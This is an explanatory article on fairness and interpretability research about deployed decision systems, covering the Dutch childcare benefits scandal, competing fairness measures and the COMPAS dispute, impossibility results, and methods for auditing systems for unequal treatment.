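# Interpretability and fairness research as a response to harms from deployed AI

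## Harms from deployed systems and the growth of two research fields

Governments and companies use statistical models to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a place in a treatment programme. Two research fields study what goes wrong when they do. Fairness research measures how such systems treat different groups of people and looks for ways to reduce unequal treatment. Interpretability research tries to show how and why a system produced a given output. Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s and now study systems ranging from simple points tables to the large language models behind chatbots.

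The two problems often occur together, as in the Netherlands, where the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and would not tell them what they had supposedly done wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, with lower-income families getting a larger share, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax office pays in advance and works out the final entitlement afterwards, so a family may have to repay some of the money. From 2011 politicians pressed the office to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. In 2013 the office's benefits division began using what it called a risk classification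 model.

The most detailed account of that model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (on the processing of applicants' nationality), published by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in July 2020. The benefits office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre. Every month the model ranked all applications by a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the hundred with the highest scores by hand. (On another occasion the office said it selected all applications scoring above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.) The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. During the check the office could withhold payment, and it usually asked the parent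 for documents.

One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The tax office said it had used this indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The office then removed it because, after retraining, it no longer helped prediction. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator was worth either 8 points or −1, so two applications that differed only in citizenship scored nine points apart. The director of the benefits office told investigators that not being Dutch raised the assessed risk but could not produce a high score by itself.

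The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch. Press accounts have misreported this, including a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, that lists dual nationality as a major risk indicator. The scorecards contradict that for this model. The confusion is understandable because the benefits office kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens in a different system for years, a practice the data protection authority also found unlawful.

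Citizenship has some bearing on eligibility for the benefit, because foreign nationals qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But a yes-or-no citizenship indicator groups a French nurse registered in Utrecht, who qualifies, with someone who doesn't qualify because they have no residence permit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reasoned that combining nationality with municipal registration or a valid permit would have predicted entitlement better while relying less on nationality. It therefore judged the cruder indicator unnecessary and discriminatory on grounds of nationality.

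Whether it was also racial discrimination is disputed. The authority found too little evidence to establish that the office intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or that it could have foreseen doing so. Amnesty International regards nationality as a component of ethnicity and called the model racial profiling. It also noted that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials working outside the model pulled the records of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

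Neither organisation had figures on parents' descent. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, later produced them from all the applications of 2014 and 2018. On average, the tax office selected parents of foreign descent for supervisory action up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). The figures are strong evidence of an unequal effect, but they don't show whether the office intended it. They also cover all of the office's enforcement, of which the model was one part.

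Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. Regulators also had trouble getting accurate answers at first. In July 2017 the tax office told the data protection authority in writing that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the director of the benefits office conceded that the office's statements had been incorrect or incomplete.

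Being picked out could ruin a parent financially. The office could reclaim everything it had paid, easily tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. If an official labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Parents with low incomes owed most, because they had received most. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. A better model would not have changed these rules, and Amnesty International presents the model as a small, though important, part of the scandal.

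A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By June 2021, some 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received money. The benefits office had by then shut the model down, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for violations that included the use of the citizenship indicator. Data-driven fraud profiling is still disputed, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination.

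### From data to a decision

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case into an output. Those facts are its features. In machine learning nobody writes the rule by hand; a computer derives it from past cases with known outcomes. In the simplest scoring models the result is a weighted sum:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, such as the distance to the childcare centre or a 1 or 0 for citizenship. Each w is a weight, and training adjusts the weights until past applications with errors tend to score high and correct ones low. A high score s means that an application resembles earlier ones with errors. It does not show that this application has an error, let alone that the parent lied.

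Someone still has to turn the score into a decision by choosing a threshold, a value above which some action is taken on the application. A lower threshold catches more faulty applications but also holds up more correct ones. In the Dutch system, the threshold seems to have depended mostly on staffing. If officials check the hundred highest-scoring applications each month, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score, so a parent's chance of being checked depends on who else applied.

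Modern neural networks replace the single sum with millions or billions of weights in successive layers, and nobody can read from those weights what one feature contributed. Language models produce text, where older models produced a number. But an employer who asks a language model to rate CVs out of ten and interviews everyone above a seven is again using a score and a cutoff.

A **protected attribute** is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law or ethics forbids certain unequal treatment. Leaving it out of the model is a weak precaution, because other features, called **proxies**, carry the same information. Postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnicity where people of different backgrounds live in different districts. The Dutch guide *Voorkom discriminatie door risicoprofilering* (on preventing discrimination through risk profiling) tells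 organisations to stop at once if a profile contains skin colour, migration background or origin, and it has a separate rule for criteria such as language proficiency and postcode. If there is doubt about whether profiling works, the guide recommends random checks instead. Random checks also reveal how common errors are among people whom the model would never have flagged.

A **disparity** is a measured difference between groups in a system's decisions or errors, whatever its cause. The twofold difference in the Dutch figures is a disparity, but the figures do not show what caused it. The citizenship indicator could have produced part of it, and so could proxies among the other indicators or officials' own choices. Some parents may also have made more mistakes because the form was in their second language. Deleting the citizenship indicator might therefore not have closed the gap.

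**Interpretability** is research into how and why a model produces its outputs, and "explainability" means the same thing when the explanation is for users. Some researchers build models that a person can read directly, while others extract explanations from models that nobody can read. The Dutch case fits this research poorly because the scorecard was quite readable. Amnesty International describes the system as a black box, which is fair from the perspective of the parents and the officials who used it. But once the data protection authority had demanded the scorecards, its investigators could see the points for nationality. The obstacle was mostly secrecy, which research on neural networks cannot remedy.

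### What each field is for

Fairness research on deployed systems aims to detect, reduce and prevent unequal treatment. Detecting it can be as simple as comparing how often a system flags each group, if someone has data on group membership. The model recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch, so a comparison by descent needed further data. Reducing unequal treatment means changing the data, the model or the threshold. The combined residence indicator that the authority described would have been a modest example. Prevention comes earlier, when a designer decides which features to include and whether to build the system at all.

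Interpretability research serves people with different needs. An engineer debugging a model needs to know whether it relies on the wrong feature. An official or regulator wants to oversee the system, which the Dutch case officers could hardly do when it gave them selections without reasons. An institution has to justify its decisions, and the person affected may want to contest them. A complete and accurate description of several dozen weights would be nearly useless to the parent, who needs to know which document to send.

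*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, defines explainability as the ability to give an understandable rationale for an output, including the key factors behind it. It places contestability, the ability to challenge or override a decision, under governance. The separation makes sense because reasons help a person who wants to appeal only if somebody has a duty to hear the appeal.

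Neither field can replace the other. If an official had told a parent that her application stood out because the childcare centre was far from her home, the explanation might have been true, but she would still have had no way of knowing that the office checked families like hers twice as often. A disparity shows that something is unequal but not which part of the system caused the inequality, so someone then has to look inside the system.

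Much interpretability research has little to do with harms from deployed systems, such as people losing benefits or jobs. Some researchers want to understand neural networks for the same reasons that biologists want to understand cells. Others worry that future systems might pursue aims their developers did not intend, and hope to detect such aims by examining the systems' internal workings. Their methods are sometimes useful for deployed systems too.

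### Growth of the research and of the record of harm

Fairness research got its first regular meeting in 2014, when computer scientists held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning alongside NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Its successors led in 2018 to a separate conference, now called FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), where lawyers and social scientists publish alongside computer scientists. A few cases from those years became standard references: the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending in US courts, commercial face analysis systems whose error rates differed across demographic groups, and a US health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients.

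Explainability research had a more military origin. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016. The agency wanted users to be able to tell when to trust a model, and it was thinking more of analysts and operators than of welfare claimants.

Stanford HAI has counted "responsible AI" papers at six conferences since 2019: FAccT, the AI ethics conference AIES, and the general conferences AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The total rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 462 concerned fairness and bias and 405 concerned transparency and explainability, up 13% and 14% from 2024. Security and safety had more papers, at 641, and grew faster, at 23%. A paper can count under more than one topic.

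The number of responsible AI papers rose nearly fivefold in six years. At the four general conferences, most of the increase came from the growth of AI research as a whole, because the conferences themselves became much larger. Responsible AI papers made up about 8% of their programme in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019, although AAAI's share reached around 13% in 2024 before falling back. The count also depends on keywords. Only 67% of papers at FAccT qualified, which suggests that the keywords miss some relevant work.

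Recorded incidents have also increased. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, added fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Stanford HAI reports 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Human editors review each submission, and coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, so serious harm done by a benefits office in a country with few reporters could go unrecorded. An automated OECD monitor, which searches more widely across news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The gap between the two counts suggests how much they depend on the method of collection.

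Most of these incidents probably do not involve biased decisions. A better hiring audit would not have prevented any of the 2025 examples that Stanford HAI describes: a chatbot that generated antisemitic abuse, scammers who used deepfake video to pose as a Chinese actor, and cloned websites of a bankrupt fabric retailer.

The rise in both papers and incidents is therefore not enough to establish whether harm drove the research, let alone whether the research reduced harm. Wider use of AI would increase both, and so would more attention from journalists. Nobody counts the decisions that AI systems make, so the rate of harm per decision is unknown, and a faulty model caught before launch may never enter a database. Harm can also take years to surface. The Dutch model went into use in 2013, and the scandal became public in 2018. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the standardised data needed to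 track progress on fairness and explainability does not exist.

Surveys of companies give slightly more direct evidence of practice. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 which AI risks they considered relevant to their organisation and which they were actively mitigating. The survey excluded China.

| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
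|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |

Attention to fairness and explainability fell on both measures, while attention to inaccuracy and cybersecurity rose. Firms may have shifted their attention to risks that cost them money directly. It may also be that many new users of AI have little reason to worry about fairness, because they use it for tasks like drafting marketing copy rather than deciding who gets a loan. The percentages combine these companies with banks and insurers, for which 22% would be alarming.

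## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens was comparing selection rates when it found that the Dutch tax office selected parents of foreign descent up to twice as often. That comparison doesn't account for whether the selected parents had made a mistake. Several other fairness measures do, and they start from a count of right and wrong decisions in each group.

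Suppose a system flags people whom it rates as high-risk, and its owner later learns who really had the outcome it was predicting. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome, flagged (true positive, TP) | 300 | 180 |
| Has the outcome, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 200 | 120 |
| No outcome, flagged (false positive, FP) | 200 | 120 |
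| No outcome, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 300 | 580 |

The **base rate**, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

**Demographic parity** holds if the system flags the same share of each group, meaning (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) is equal across groups. Here it fails, because the system flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The moral idea is that burdens and opportunities should fall on groups in proportion to their size, even if their base rates differ for historical reasons. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. An employer can also satisfy it carelessly, by hiring the best male applicants and an equal share of female applicants chosen at random.

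**Equalized odds**, a name that Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016, holds if two error rates are equal across groups. The **false positive rate**, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. The **false negative rate**, FNR = FN / (FN + TP), is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. In the example, the false negative rate is 40% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 17.1% in group B. Equalized odds reflects the idea that people who have behaved alike should face the same risk of a mistake. An honest parent in group A has reason to complain, because she is more than twice as likely to face a wrongful check as one in group B.

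The **positive predictive value**, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 60% in both groups, so the system has predictive parity. This measure is meant to ensure that a flag is equally strong evidence against a person from either group. Otherwise the official reading it has a reason to treat the groups differently.

**Calibration** applies the same idea to scores. A score S is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B) for every value s, where Y = 1 means the person has the outcome. For example, among people who score 7, the outcome occurs equally often in both groups. A calibrated score can still lack predictive parity at a given threshold, because one group's flagged members may cluster just above the threshold while the other group's score much higher.

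Calibration does not rule out deliberate discrimination. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and so scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates.

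### The COMPAS dispute

Journalists and the software company Northpointe argued over these measures in 2016. Northpointe's commercial tool COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the American news organisation tested COMPAS. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants while they await trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a random sample of 400 cases.

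ProPublica counted a defendant as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores. For the defendants it could follow for two years, it reported:

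| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score above 4 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score above 4 | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. The ratio was even higher with a stricter cutoff, which some critics thought more appropriate. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

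Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare and pointed to the predictive values, which it found to be equal across races. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later brand, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Chouldechova confirmed most of both sides' statistics using the same data. The scores were approximately calibrated, and the positive predictive values were about equal at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but the error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs.

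Both sides could be right because they measured different things. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had a high score, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with high scores reoffended. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's figure, while a judge looking at a score needs Northpointe's.

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) drew a less-noticed comparison between the share of each group that COMPAS flagged and the share that reoffended. By ProPublica's counts, 59% of Black defendants were flagged and 51% reoffended, compared with 35% and 39% of white defendants. On this measure the tool was harsher on Black defendants, even though flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate.

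The exact figures deserve some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year datasets, which many researchers have reused.

### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have removed the gap in error rates while keeping everything else equal, because simple arithmetic links the measures. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome, and the system catches all but the share it misses:

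TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value fixes how many false positives accompany each true positive. If PPV is 0.6, for example, there are four false positives for every six true ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Substituting the two lines above gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

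This is true of any flagging system, whether a neural network or a tired official produced the flags. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The invented table above came from setting PPV to 0.6 and FNR to 0.4 in both groups:

- Group A (base rate 50%): 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 40%
- Group B (base rate 30%): 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 17.1%

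Making the false positive rates match requires something else to change. Lowering group A's rate to 17.1% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would raise its false negative rate from 40% to 74%, so the system would miss about three-quarters of the people it was built to find. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing both false positive rates and predictive values in COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She suggests that it may be better in some cases to let the predictive values differ, for example by setting a separate cutoff for each group.

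One might hope to avoid the problem by reporting a graded score instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that this does not help. They considered scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
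- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for a fair risk score. Within each group, the outcome should occur as often as the score predicts. People who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the data allow perfect prediction.

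The reason takes only a few lines. Call the average score of people without the outcome x and that of people with it y. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Only one value of p then solves the equation, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where both sides are zero for any p. In that case everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

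Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a score that meets them may still be useless. If 30% of each group will reoffend, a tool that gives every defendant a score of 0.3 meets all three conditions but does not help a judge distinguish defendants who will reoffend from those who won't.

The conflict extends to other measures. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common ones and found twelve maximal combinations, meaning sets that can be satisfied together but to which no other measure from the seven can be added. Seven of these combinations are pairs and five are triples, so in general a system can satisfy at most three of the seven measures at once.

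### Fairness to individuals

All these measures compare group averages, which can be equal even when individuals are treated badly. For example, a bank could equalise two groups' false positive rates by refusing some sound applicants at random. Two other definitions concern how each person is treated.

**Individual fairness** comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Its principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment, which they wrote as

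D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probability of each decision the system could make about person x, and D measures how far apart these probabilities are for two people. d measures how different the two people are for the task. If d is 0.1 for two applicants for childcare benefit, their chances of being checked may differ by at most ten percentage points.

Someone has to choose d, the measure of how similar two people are, and most of the moral disagreement is about that choice. For example, people may disagree about whether two families should count as different because one lives further from the childcare centre. If d includes fluency in Dutch, a system can treat migrants worse and still satisfy the definition of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that the 2012 paper gives no way to measure similarity. They would compare people by risk, so that two defendants equally likely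 to commit a violent crime count as alike. This is more definite, but it makes the system's fairness depend on the quality of the risk estimates.

**Counterfactual fairness**, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns what would have happened to the same person with a different protected attribute. For a person with attribute a and other features x, the condition is

P(Ŷ under a | x, a) = P(Ŷ under a′ | x, a)

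where Ŷ is the system's output and a′ is any other value of the attribute. Checking it requires a causal model, a diagram with equations that state which facts about a person influence which others. The analyst uses the model to infer the person's background circumstances from the known facts. She then changes the attribute, recalculates everything that depends on it and runs the system again.

Changing a loan applicant's ethnicity in the model can also change proxies such as her postcode, so a lender whose score relies on postcode could fail the fairness test even if it never recorded ethnicity.

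The weakness of causal measures of fairness is that they depend on a causal model, and two models that fit the same data equally well can lead to different conclusions about whether a decision was fair. It is also unclear which effects of an attribute should count as unfair. For example, if discrimination kept someone out of a good school, people could disagree about whether an employer must disregard the missing qualification.

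Counterfactual fairness can conflict with calibration when men and women reoffend at different rates. COMPAS did not take sex into account in Broward County, and women there reoffended less often than men with the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women who scored 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men who scored 7 did so more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 reoffended about as often as a man with a 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to correct this. But a score that is lower because the defendant is a woman is not counterfactually fair, since she would have scored higher as a man.

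### How much the conflict matters

Researchers disagree about how much the impossibility results matter. Berk, Heidari, Jabbari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call the implications "huge". Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mostly show conflicts between measures that were poor guides to fairness.

How much the conflict matters depends partly on how much the base rates differ. With base rates of 32% and 30% instead of 50% and 30%, the worked example gives false positive rates of 18.8% and 17.1%, a gap that few people would challenge in court. In a small group, the gap could easily be noise. If a group has only ten members without the outcome, one more wrong flag raises its false positive rate by ten points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore recommends statistical tests adapted to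 group size rather than a fixed limit on the measured difference.

Small departures from exact equality can help too. Suppose the base rates are still 50% and 30%, but a flag is right 65% of the time in group A and 55% in group B. With false negative rates still at 40%, the false positive rates become 32% and 21%, which halves the original gap. Chouldechova found a similar improvement in the COMPAS data when she allowed predictive values to differ slightly. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the closer a score comes to meeting all three of their conditions, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

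*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes another way to avoid the conflict. The theorems apply when the same output must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. A designer can instead require calibrated scores and then equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions made from them. This removes the contradiction but may greatly reduce accuracy. In one experiment, Corbett-Davies and Goel averaged together their own risk estimates for larger and larger groups of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants in Broward County. The false positive rate fell to the white level only when the estimates ranked Black defendants hardly better than chance, which would have made detention close to random.

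#### Whether error rates measure fairness

The more basic objection is that unequal error rates may not be unfair at all. Suppose a judge knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains those at 60%. In one group of 1,000, half are at 60%. Of the 500 people detained, 200 would not have reoffended, and 400 of the 500 released do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/600, or 33%. In another group of 1,000, only a quarter are at 60%, and the same calculation gives 100/700, or 14%. The false positive rates differ by a factor of more than two, even though the judge knows every defendant's risk and applies the same standard to everyone.

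Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination would show up at the margin, as a lower risk threshold for detaining people from one group than from the other. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin, so they depend heavily on how risk is distributed in each group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) draws the strongest conclusion from such arguments, that whether false positive rates are equal has no direct bearing on fairness.

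Corbett-Davies and Goel would have judges use the best available risk estimates and apply one threshold to everyone. If detention does harm c and preventing a violent crime has benefit b, a judge should detain a defendant whose risk r satisfies r × b > c, or r > c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the threshold at 25%. In the Broward data, equalising false positive rates as efficiently as possible would move the threshold to about 17% for white defendants and about 31% for black defendants. They argue that this could harm black communities too, because most victims of violence know their attacker, and so those communities would suffer much of the harm from releasing high-risk people.

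They add an example of a falling false positive rate that nobody should welcome. If police began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences and judges released them all before trial, there would be more Black defendants who neither reoffended nor sat in jail. The false positive rate for Black defendants would drop even though nobody was better off.

This is a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but a gap may still be harmful. A single threshold is best only if the harms of detention and crime are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants may do more harm to society, which could justify different thresholds. A single threshold also does not remove the burden on innocent people in the group with the higher false positive rate.

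#### Who bears the errors

Chouldechova measured that burden directly. Suppose a court gives defendants it labels high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the average penalties of Black and white defendants is

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If the penalties differed by twelve months, ProPublica's error rates would mean that Black defendants who never reoffend serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who never reoffend. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

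The calculation would be different if the score led to help. Some US probation services use risk scores to decide who gets support to stay out of trouble. The people the system misses lose out, so the false negative rate matters more. In the Dutch benefits case, a false positive could mean withholding a payment from a parent who had done nothing wrong, while a false negative cost the treasury some money. It would be odd to judge that system mainly by whether its flags were equally accurate across groups. In cancer screening, by contrast, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan.

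This suggests choosing the measure after finding out how a mistake affects the person concerned. That won't settle every case, because one decision can harm several people. A judge who wrongly releases a violent defendant harms someone other than the defendant, and Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative in criminal justice costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive.

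#### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Every calculation on COMPAS so far has treated an arrest as if it were a crime. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show base rates of 32% and 20%. A model trained on those records will rate the first group as riskier, and an audit that uses the same records may well find the model calibrated. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it is the only group measure here that ignores the outcome, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a correct flag from a wrong one.

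Criminal records miss many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many defendants who appear not to have reoffended may therefore not have been caught. This distorts comparisons between groups if police catch one group's offenders more often. That seems to happen with drug offences in the United States, where Black and Hispanic offenders are more likely than white offenders to be arrested. Detention also hides outcomes, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

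Corbett-Davies and Goel consider such errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. As a partial remedy, they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where the racial make-up of those arrested roughly matches victims' reports of their attackers. The rates still differ by race in the Broward records, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. If those figures are close to the true rates of violent reoffending, better data would reduce the conflict between the measures but not remove it.

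## Testing deployed systems for unequal treatment

Anyone calculating a false positive rate for each group has to find out which decisions were right or wrong and which group each person belongs to. They do this through an **audit**, a structured test of a system's behaviour by its maker, its user or an outsider. ProPublica could audit COMPAS from outside because it obtained the scores and court records. Few companies have to hand over such records, so outside auditors often build their own test cases and run them through the system.

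### From a question to a report

An auditor starts by choosing a decision and the groups to compare, because whether a hiring tool is fair is too vague a question to test. She can test whether the tool puts women above the interview cutoff as often as men. Broad groups can hide a problem. A tool that fails mostly on Black women may look acceptable both when she compares women with men and when she compares Black with white applicants, because each comparison averages Black women with people the tool treats better.

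Someone testing a tool for unequal treatment needs a set of cases and needs to know each person's group. A company's logs record what happened to real applicants, but the groups may differ in experience or in other ways that matter to the decision. Invented cases let the tester control what differs, though they may not resemble the applications the tool usually receives.

The next step is to compute the difference between groups and its uncertainty. US employment regulators use a rough screen called the four-fifths rule. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its **impact ratio**, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If a tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits.

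Finally, an audit's results have to reach someone who can act on them, such as a developer who can retrain the model or a customer who can change the decision threshold or cancel the contract. Neither has much reason to act if the audit reports averages across unnamed products.

### Small groups

If a system makes mistakes on a share p of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

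A 10% error rate measured on 50 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Testing 5,000 people, a hundred times as many, shrinks the margin only tenfold, to about 0.8 points.

Comparing two groups is harder because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another. The second rate is twice the first, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the auditor can't rule out that the system treats the groups alike. She would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Even an employer with thousands of applicants may have fewer than 200 who are Native American women.

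The auditor can get larger samples by pooling several years of data or merging small groups. Pooling assumes that the system stayed the same, and merging can hide differences between the groups that were combined. If the auditor instead tests many small groups separately at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance even if the system is fair.

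### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't record race at all, and auditors then have to infer it. In the United States, they often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is ten times as likely as a white person to live in her district. The weights are 0.4 × 10 = 4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the method gives a probability of 4 / 4.6, or 87%, that she is Black.

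Mistakes in guessing people's race can shrink or inflate the disparity an auditor measures. For example, a bank might reject 30% of its 1,000 Black applicants and 10% of its 1,000 white applicants, while the auditor's method assigns a fifth of each group to the other. If the misclassified applicants were rejected at the same rate as the rest of their actual group, the auditor will measure rejection rates of 26% and 14%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

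The misclassified applicants probably aren't typical, because the method relies on addresses. Black applicants who are misclassified as white tend to live in mostly white districts, which may be richer. If the bank rejects 10% of them, but rejects 30% of the white applicants misclassified as Black, the measured rejection rates become 34% for applicants classified as Black and 6% for those classified as white. The measured gap is now 28 points, although the bank's decisions haven't changed.

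Auditors can ask people directly for their race and gender, but some won't answer. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study from the hiring-software company Eightfold, used applications from people who had stated their race, their gender or both. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 74.0% of white women and 69.9% of white men above the cutoff, but 68.5% of white candidates overall. The overall figure is presumably lower than both because it includes people who gave their race but not their gender, and who scored worse. An audit limited to people who answered both questions would have left them out.

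### Gender Shades and its follow-up

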